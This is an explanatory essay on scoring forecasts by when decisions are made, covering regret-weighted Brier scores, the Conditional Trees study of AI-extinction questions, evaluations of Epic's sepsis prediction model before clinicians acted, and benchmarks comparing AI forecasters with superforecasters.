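The rule follows from adding up regret. When someone acts on a forecast, their regret is L, the loss that the precaution would avoid, multiplied by the single-threshold charge: c for a false alarm, 1 − c for a miss and 0 for the right choice. Let πₜ be the probability that a decision falls on date t, and Lₜ the loss that a precaution on that date could still avoid. If people's thresholds differ, let wₜ(c) be the share of decisions on that date with threshold c. Then

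expected regret = sum over all dates t of πₜ × Lₜ × (∫ from 0 to 1 of wₜ(c) × charge(c, pₜ, y) dc)

where pₜ is the forecast on date t and y is the outcome. Dividing by the sum of πₜ × Lₜ turns this into a weighted average. The formula treats stakes and thresholds as unrelated, so if people with low thresholds also have more to lose, their decisions need more weight. A question can have several decisions, so the πₜ needn't add up to 1.

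Some familiar scores are special cases.

| Decision dates | Thresholds | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| One known date | One known threshold | Single-threshold charge on that date |
| One known date | Evenly spread | Half the Brier score on that date |
| All dates equally likely, equal stakes | Evenly spread | Half the time-averaged Brier score |
| Later dates more likely or with higher stakes | Evenly spread | Half a late-weighted Brier score |

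Giving later dates more weight is therefore appropriate when decisions tend to come late or when late decisions matter more. Schuler and colleagues justify it differently, arguing that late errors reveal more about a forecaster's skill.

Under weighted Brier scoring, which of the two forecasters scores better depends only on the share of weight given to the first 20 days. If that share is v, A's score is 0.64v + 0.0025(1 − v) and B's is 0.16, so A does better only if v is below about 25%. Equal weights give those days 20%, slightly under that threshold, so A scores better.

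Suppose the firm is certain to make the launch decision on day 20, with 10 at stake. There is also a 50% chance that it will have to decide on day 50 whether to replace the library in an older product. Replacing it would cost 2 and avoid a loss of 4. The weights are 1 × 10 = 10 for day 20 and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for day 50, so day 20 gets 83% of the total. A's weighted Brier score is 0.534, and B's is still 0.160.

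Adding the actual thresholds changes the comparison again. The threshold for replacing the library is 2/4, or 0.50. On day 50, A's forecast is 0.95 and B's is 0.60, so either forecast would lead the firm to replace it. A's better accuracy that day therefore saves the firm nothing, while on day 20 A's forecast leads to a regret of 7 and B's leads to none.

The weights, which the evaluator again has to fix in advance, could come from a board calendar or from the dates of earlier launches.

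### Decisions that people can revise

Precautions take time, so the decision may come well before the event. If the firm needs ten days to replace the library, a forecast that rises nine days before the attack comes too late for a full replacement. If a partial replacement would still avoid half of a loss of 10 for the same cost of 3, the threshold for acting rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The date also gets less weight because less is at stake.

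If the firm can switch a precaution on and off, it needs a forecast of the chance of an attack that day, so being able to act on any day doesn't by itself justify time-averaging the scores of a longer-range forecast. Suppose an attack would cost 10, and extra security costs 0.1 a day and stops an attack only on the days when it is running. The firm should pay for security when the chance of an attack that day is above 1%. A forecast of 0.95 on day 1 that the library will suffer an attack within 100 days gets an excellent Brier score if the attack comes on day 100, but a firm that paid for security from day 1 would spend 9.9 before it was needed.

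Many decisions are between these extremes, because people can revise them but large changes are expensive. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, ask how much accuracy at each lead time (the time between a forecast and the date it concerns) is worth in such decisions. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a level of activity in each period, such as a firm's output, and loses more the further that level is from the period's ideal. Changing the level also has a cost, which rises with the square of the change. One change of four units therefore costs four times as much as four changes of one unit, so early warning is useful because it lets the decision-maker adjust gradually.

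Millner and Heyen first consider a small improvement in accuracy at one lead time, ignoring the other forecasts the decision-maker will receive. The value of an improvement m periods ahead, relative to the same improvement one period ahead, is

β^(m−1) × (1/φ)^(m−1) × (1 − (a²β)^m) / (1 − a²β)

The first term is smaller for distant periods because people discount the future by a factor of β per period. The second is larger for distant periods because people start out less certain about them, and a lower φ means that uncertainty grows faster. The third is also larger for distant periods because an early warning lets people change gradually. The parameter a, which is between 0 and 1, rises with the cost of change. With β = 0.95, φ = 0.90 and a high cost of change (a = 0.58), accuracy ten periods ahead seems to be worth 2.4 times as much as accuracy one period ahead.

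The conclusion changes once the model includes later forecasts, because next month's forecast can correct this month's mistakes. Millner and Heyen let the decision-maker divide a fixed amount of accuracy among all lead times. The best division puts most of it one to four periods ahead and very little beyond ten periods, even when changes are very costly. The reason, as in the audit example, is that better information will arrive before the decision-maker has to commit.

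People often assume that planning for an uncertain distant future requires long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Some of Arrow's colleagues found that their month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

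Millner and Heyen's result applies only to decisions that people can revise. They acknowledge that one-off decisions with a fixed lead time, such as which crop to plant, benefit from accuracy at that lead time. Their model also assumes that the decision-maker's actions don't affect conditions, and that an error of a given size does the same harm in all conditions.

### When the forecast sets the date

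The weighting formula assumes that πₜ doesn't depend on the forecasts being scored, but an alarming forecast often leads to an immediate decision. In Jewson and colleagues' example, a bad enough forecast on Thursday leads the organiser to cancel, so nobody uses Friday's forecast for that event. If an evaluator scores only the forecasts that organisers used, the Friday sample will be mostly weekends that looked fine on Thursday. Two forecasters who raise the alarm at different times will have scores from different sets of weekends, so comparing those scores would be unfair. Forecasters may also have a reason to misreport. For example, if a firm scores only the forecast that triggers its decision, a forecaster may withhold a warning for a day.

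Taking the weights from an outside schedule avoids both problems. Using the dates on which a large crowd's forecast would have triggered a decision may work nearly as well, if one person has little effect on the crowd. But a user who relied on this forecaster might have acted on different dates.

Another option is to score the whole stream of forecasts by what it would have cost to follow it, including the cost of waiting. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 0.55 today and expects to know the answer tomorrow. The firm acts when the forecast is above 0.50, because its precaution costs 5 and avoids a loss of 10. An honest forecast leads the firm to pay 5 now. If the forecaster withholds the warning until tomorrow, the expected cost is 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, plus the cost of waiting a day. The forecaster therefore does best by giving the warning today if waiting costs more than 2.25. If waiting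 costs less, the firm would also be better off waiting, and should change its rule so that an honest forecast doesn't trigger immediate action. This method aligns the forecaster's interests with the firm's, but it produces only one result per question and depends on the firm's costs being right.

### Equal weights or one date?

Time averaging makes most sense for a public forecast with many users whose decisions the publisher never hears about. Suppose a different company decides on each of the 100 days whether to adopt the library permanently, each has 10 at stake, and their thresholds are evenly spread. After the attack, the companies' total regret is 65 if they used A's forecasts and 80 if they used B's. A's forecasts were therefore more useful to them, which matches A's better time-averaged score.

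Equal weights are still an assumption about the users, and so are evenly spread thresholds. If all 100 companies had a threshold of 0.30, those that used A's forecasts on the first 20 days would have had a total regret of 140, and with B's forecasts they would have had none. A publisher could reduce the guesswork by recording when people read its forecasts or asking what they use them for.

An organiser can score everyone on day 20 of every question, whether or not anyone had a decision to make that day. This gives as many separate outcomes as a time average, which an employer might also prefer as a measure of general skill because someone who forecasts well on most days may also forecast well on day 20. Scoring on day 20 has the advantage of measuring accuracy with the amount of evidence the employer will have.

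Scoring a single date makes most sense when a firm has one known deadline, a lot to lose and no way to reverse its choice. But the launch may slip, and a score that ignores every other day would then measure the wrong forecast. To allow for this, the firm can spread the weight over the dates on which it might launch. In the library example, B still has the better weighted Brier score unless the chance that the launch will slip past day 20 is more than about 75%.

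Forecasters might also stop working after the deadline, when the firm may still need to decide whether to withdraw the product. If the firm expects to face that decision, the formula already gives the decision a weight, so forecasters have a reason to keep working.

The forum post *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* questions how much either kind of score matters. It argues that decision-makers don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, and that the benefit comes when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart. The post is often right about small differences. If the justified risk is 0.32 and a forecast of 0.30 leads the firm to launch, its expected loss is only 0.2 more than with a delay. If the justified risk is 0.60 and A's 0.20 leads it to launch, the extra loss is 3. But the firm would delay whether the forecast was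 0.50 or 0.90, so people who find a large disagreement should check whether their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold before spending time resolving it.

### Which questions are worth asking?

Someone has to choose a useful question before choosing a date to score. In *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the questions whose answers would be most informative about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person named events that would greatly change their estimate, and the researchers turned these into 75 questions with precise resolution rules.

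Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a smaller set. The superforecasters then took about 20 minutes per question to estimate how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. In the end, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. (Only seven of the eight rated most of the popular ones.)

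McCaslin and colleagues call their measure the value of information, but it means the expected change in a person's belief, not the expected improvement in a decision. If p is someone's current estimate and q is their estimate after learning the answer, the size of the change is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The measure averages this over the two possible answers, weighted by the probability the person gives each. The result is how much they expect their logarithmic score on extinction to improve if they learn the answer. McCaslin and colleagues then express it as a percentage of what the person would gain from knowing for certain whether extinction will happen.

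Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative on average as popular questions for the same period (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The highest-rated question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people without an effective global response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best popular question scored 0.28%.

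A question's average score can depend on one person. The second-highest-scoring question, with an average of 3.6%, was whether, by 2030, AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from doing things such as voting or using their bank accounts. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but said that if it happened, they would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven people averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions within the main survey were statistically significant.

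The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The researchers had chosen most of them for their promising first-round scores, which came partly from the same superforecasters, but had chosen the popular questions mainly for how many people had answered them. The result is therefore some evidence that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is, but weaker evidence that an average interview produces better questions than an average contributor to a forecasting site.

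The panel's views were also unusual. All eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction below 1%, averaging about 0.25%. Eleven experts who rated some of the same questions averaged 17%, and they disagreed with the superforecasters about what would be informative. A question about whether safely aligned, human-level AI would still not exist by 2070 scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. Only four to six experts answered each question. McCaslin and colleagues add that many participants struggled at first to give consistent conditional forecasts, and that nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are.

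Even a larger panel would not show which questions are most useful for a decision. By the same measure, the forecaster who says 0.29 or 0.01 about the library attack provides 6.8% of the maximum information, more than any question in the superforecasters' ratings, but those forecasts are worth nothing to the firm. The forecaster who says 0.32 or 0.22 provides only 1.0%, but those forecasts are worth 0.06.

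A very informative question can also be valuable for a decision if the answer would move someone's estimate past their threshold for acting. Suppose a government would act on an extinction risk above 1%, and shares the beliefs of the superforecaster whose estimate would jump from 0.1% to 10% if the event in the question happened. The government would act only if that event happened. Learning the answer would reduce its expected loss by 45%, as long as the precaution still worked by then. The study's measure does not account for whether a precaution would still work, so a question that resolves in 2050 can get a high rating even if the decisions it affects must be made decades earlier.

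## What happened when hospital risk predictions were scored before doctors acted?

Hospital researchers have come close to scoring a widely used AI model's predictions on the day someone had to make a choice, which none of the forecasting tournaments did with people's forecasts. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases.

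The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the medical records software that the US company Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Its first version scored a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, so each hospital stay produced many predictions. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the total into a risk. The software alerted staff when a patient's score reached a level the hospital had chosen.

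A sepsis alert is most useful before treatment begins. Once the doctor has sent blood to the laboratory and ordered antibiotics, it adds little to what they already suspect. Staff who get too many needless alarms also start to ignore them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

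### One model scored at three stages

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version on 77,582 adult stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 stays (4.9%). The researchers counted sepsis when a patient met either of two official US definitions, one for public health surveillance and one for judging hospital quality.

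The researchers scored the model three times on the same patients, changing only which predictions they included. The first test used every prediction until the patient left hospital, including those made after sepsis began. The second used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, which is how researchers usually test such models. The third also left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. These signs were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). In each test, a patient's score was the highest of the included predictions, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, as it did in the hospital.

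| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases flagged) | Positive predictive value (share of flagged patients who had sepsis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, which gives 0.50. The positive predictive value was also close to the share of all patients who had sepsis (4.9%), so picking patients at random would have found sepsis about as often as following the alerts.

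The difference between the second and third rows is large because doctors usually acted before the patient met the criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, they had already ordered at least one of the four tests or treatments. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met, and the median lactate order came 43 minutes before. The usual test therefore credits the model for predictions that came too late to prompt the doctor's first order.

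### How doctors' suspicions get into the score

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the patient's record, the model recalculates the risk at 2:20, and the score jumps. The patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 3:00. A test that includes every prediction before 3:00 counts this as a successful early warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it.

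Version 1 was especially prone to leakage because antibiotics were one of its inputs. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis during development as the time when a doctor intervened. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, while an earlier Michigan study using a definition closer to the official ones found 0.63.

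Kamran and colleagues also repeated their test with each type of order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before a blood culture order, which doctors often place when they strongly suspect sepsis. It was 0.61 for predictions made before a fluid order, almost the same as in the usual test. But only 29% of sepsis patients had one, so this restriction removed few predictions.

The fall could have causes other than leakage, because stopping earlier also leaves the model with less data and a harder task. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. To check the effect of this, Kamran and colleagues first divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders available when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria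 were met, though the gap was smaller for patients with more data.

They then built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, a drop of 0.09, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. If the simple model's drop measures the effect of predicting earlier with less data, that effect explains more than half of the Epic model's fall, and reliance on doctors' behaviour explains the rest. This split is rough because the models differ in other ways. The evidence does not fully support the commentary's claim that the Epic model had learned doctors' suspicions rather than physiology. But neither model could rank patients before doctors acted, which matters more than the cause to a hospital deciding whether to use the alerts.

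### The second version held up better

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis, at four US health systems. The researchers first tested predictions made before the patient met the criteria, then only those made before a doctor's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The table gives the results for version 2. The last two rows use an alert level that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site, and the warning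 times cover only patients the model caught.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before a doctor's first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before a doctor's first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Positive predictive value before sepsis criteria | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

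Version 2 was nearly as accurate before doctors acted as it was before the criteria were met. In both cases, it did better than version 1 on the same patients at every site. Version 1's AUROC before the criteria were met ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Kamran and colleagues' result therefore shouldn't be applied to version 2.

Some features of the study make version 2 look better than a doctor on a ward would find it. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later counted towards a sepsis classification. This effect was probably small, because the sepsis rate didn't change when hospitals introduced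 version 2.

Doctors' decisions also affect which patients count as having sepsis. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. Researchers identify a suspected infection in hospital records by looking for a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom doctors never treated can't count as a case the model detected.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the sepsis model on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group without showing staff the scores. The AUROC varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 with the definition used to judge hospital quality, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, and 0.85 with the definition used for public health surveillance.

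They also repeated the pre-treatment test and concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, leaving out predictions made after an order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but the study dated onset from those same orders, so there were hardly any later predictions to leave out. Leaving out predictions made after the first lactate order was a more demanding test, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which depends on how common sepsis is among the patients tested, improved, so the mix of patients had probably changed and timing may not explain the whole fall.

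The choice of patients had an equally large effect. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Most of these people had nothing like sepsis, so a model can easily rank them below a seriously ill patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, so comparing their 0.47 with the newer figures exaggerates the improvement. The side-by-side test by Wong and colleagues is better evidence.

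### One score per patient or one per prediction

Most of these results use one score per patient, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with scoring every prediction, using 31,951 stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at the three hospitals of the Tufts system near Boston. The model was version 2 without local retraining, and staff couldn't see its scores.

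For the per-patient test, the researchers took each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. For the per-prediction test, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

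The per-patient method uses the outcome to choose which predictions to score. A nurse who sees a high score on Monday doesn't know whether the patient will develop sepsis on Thursday, so can't tell whether Monday's score falls within the eight hours that the method scores. If sepsis begins on Thursday, the per-patient test discards Monday's alert, while the per-prediction test counts it as a false alarm because sepsis did not follow within eight hours.

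Taking each patient's highest score also tends to give higher scores to whichever group has more predictions per patient. If the scores were pure noise, a patient with 30 predictions would have a higher maximum than a patient with 10 three times in four, because any of the 40 scores would be equally likely to be the highest. At Tufts, the median stay without sepsis was only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a misleadingly high score and so raised the AUROC.

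In Kamran and colleagues' data, the bias probably went the other way. The median sepsis patient met the criteria after 5 hours, or about 15 predictions, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, or about 258 predictions. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much weaker than it would be if scores were pure noise, but it could help explain an AUROC below 0.50. The bias would have affected their simple model too, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than either AUROC alone.

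*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measured this effect with a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Records of patients with sepsis can end at onset, but other patients have no such end point. When the researchers ended the other patients' records after similar lengths of time, the AUROC for highest scores rose by 0.08. Scoring every hourly prediction gave an AUROC of 0.67, while scoring one prediction six hours before onset gave 0.61. Scoring a fixed number of hours before onset has the same problem as measuring forecasts by their distance from resolution, because staff can't know at the time how far away onset is.

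A per-patient test measures whether the model flagged someone at any point before sepsis, which is useful to a hospital that would put flagged patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay. A doctor deciding whether to act on an alert would get more from a per-prediction test, which measures whether sepsis is likely soon after an alert. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to check 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at some point in the stay, but 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours.

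Other per-prediction results for version 2 are much better than the one from Tufts. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an 8-hour window. Both studies used locally retrained models, which may explain part of the difference.

How the studies combined hours may explain more of it. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same stage of their stay. The other studies seem to have pooled all hours. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and alerts were also most common soon after arrival. This pattern raises the AUROC of a model that gives everyone a higher score on arrival if the hours are pooled, but not if each hour is scored separately.

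### What happens when staff mute alerts?

Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour mute to their per-prediction test, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

Suppose a patient's risk score triggers an alert at 9:00 and sepsis begins at 18:00. The alert counts as false because sepsis began nine hours later. Alerts between 10:00 and 17:00 would have counted as correct, but muting hides them. Patients who develop sepsis often have early alerts like this, so muting removes many of the predictions that would have raised the model's score. But the test may be too harsh, because staff who saw the 9:00 alert were warned and could have watched the patient more closely.

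Without muting, a model can set off more alarms than staff can manage. In the Berlin study, at an alert level that caught 80% of cases, patients without sepsis set off 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. A four-hour mute reduced this to 0.14 an hour, or about three a day. A hospital considering a model should therefore test it with the muting rule it plans to use, since that rule determines which predictions staff will see.

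### Finding the moment of decision

Doctors' orders show only roughly when they made up their minds. A doctor may suspect sepsis for an hour before ordering anything, or may order a lactate test as a routine check. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*) asked 153 clinicians to read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. People reading a case description may be more alert to sepsis than a doctor with a full ward, but the result suggests that a prediction can come hours before a patient meets the definition and still come after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

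The first order is also the wrong cut-off when doctors overlook a patient's sepsis. In Kamran and colleagues' data, 15% of sepsis cases had no relevant order before the patient met the criteria. A model could do the most good for these patients, but they have little influence on an AUROC that covers everyone. Kamran and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from records which patients a doctor would otherwise have missed.

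Even a high AUROC before the first order wouldn't show that the alerts are worth having, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Dutta and colleagues found that an alert level of 9 caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. They also found that the model had a net benefit only at low action thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. An alert might therefore justify a quick check by a nurse but not a course of antibiotics.

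### Did alerts change treatment or save lives?

When Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other research had linked the same model to 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. That figure came from comparing patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that the comparison identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases. If 20 of 100 severe cases die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also record 50 mild cases who all survive, the rate falls to 13%, although the number of deaths is still 20.

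*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* used statistical models based on earlier patients to estimate what would have happened without Epic's alerts. After staff at one health system could see the scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%, and 43.5% received antibiotics, compared with an expected 47.0%. But the alerts had been visible for only four months, and sepsis was less common during that time than before. Other changes in the patients or their care could explain some of the improvement.

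Studies of other models have similar weaknesses. Patients whose doctors confirmed an alert from a system called TREWS within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, according to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. But the doctors chose which alerts to confirm quickly and may have responded differently to patients with better prospects.

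Randomised trials avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. One trial switched on alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, at different sites in a random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the main measure of early treatment was 39.0% with visible alerts and 38.9% without, and that they had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that alerts in a Thai hospital raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

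The same review describes a trial with 598 sepsis patients in a US emergency department. Alerts that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, versus 22.5 in the other group. The alerts appear to have come from version 1 of Epic's model, since ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a matching trial.

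This benefit is compatible with the finding that the model ranked Michigan inpatients no better than chance before doctors acted. Version 1 was more accurate at some other hospitals, and an alert can speed up treatment even if it reveals nothing new about the patient. A doctor who has ordered a lactate test still has to decide on antibiotics, and someone then has to prepare and give them. The pharmacist's involvement may also have mattered more than the model's score, but the trial can't separate their effects because patients in the alert group got both.

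## How accurate are AI forecasters, and at which moments have they been tested?

The sepsis researchers could score predictions at the moment of decision because hospital records show when doctors placed their orders. Tests of AI systems that forecast world events rarely have such a record, so the organisers usually choose the forecast dates. On those dates, the best systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as elite human forecasters and usually somewhat less accurate than busy prediction markets.

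Most AI forecasters run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A typical system searches the news, produces several probabilities for the same question and combines them.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

ForecastBench is a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions. All forecasts are due on the same date, and the benchmark doesn't score updates. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest are market questions, taken from public forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Entrants give one forecast on each market question and up to eight on each dataset question, for different resolution dates. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, those dates range from a week to ten years ahead.

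In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value, or the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the forecasters were equally accurate, was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI. It was 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The gaps are now small enough to be due to chance, though this doesn't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

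AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July some entries ranked above them in preliminary results. Market questions were harder for AI systems. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while looking up a lot of data helps with dataset questions. In late June, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

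The superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. To compare the two groups, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. On those 57 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017. Cassi's system leads it by 0.022 on later questions. The comparison is fair only if the market was about as hard to beat in both sets.

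Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the result, objects to this baseline in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the benchmark compares steadily improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Its clients get teams that discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Teamwork did improve accuracy in the IARPA tournament, so a team baseline would probably be harder to match.

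The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but had published no results from it by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off round to go out of date in the same way. It would prefer a continuing contest with updates, several time horizons and questions proposed by decision-makers.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% before rising again. Interest rate meetings have fixed dates, so it is easy to compare forecasts made the same length of time before each one. But when the event happens, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the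 Brier score by only 0.0064, and a few such meetings aren't enough to tell whether certainty was justified.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same new questions, so its human baseline isn't out of date. In its FutureEval tournaments, developers enter forecasting programs, or bots, and ten professional forecasters answer a share of the questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast.

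The scores are spot scores, which measure each forecast at a single time. In the second-quarter 2025 tournament, Metaculus gave the professionals two days to forecast each question before it closed, so Metaculus set the date and later updates didn't count. The questions in the spring 2026 tournament resolved within about five months.

The head-to-head score uses the same logarithmic rule as the Peer score, and a negative number means the bots did worse. The table's last column expresses each gap as a yes-or-no forecast. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the intervals for the first five tournaments, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) gives the latest score.

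| Tournament | Bot team's score (95% interval) | Professionals' equivalent of a 50% bot forecast for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) | 56% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1) | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) | 60% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 (p = 0.935) | 50.1% |

By summer 2026, the professionals' lead had shrunk to just 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring, though individual rankings are noisy. The choice of bots also matters, because the combined forecast of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08 against the professionals.

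Bots also do well in open tournaments, but their rank depends partly on how many questions the other entrants forecast on. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the site's Spring 2026 Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. More specialised bots have since done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

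### Can a system score well by repeating the market price?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, recorded ten days before forecasts are due. A system could do well just by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

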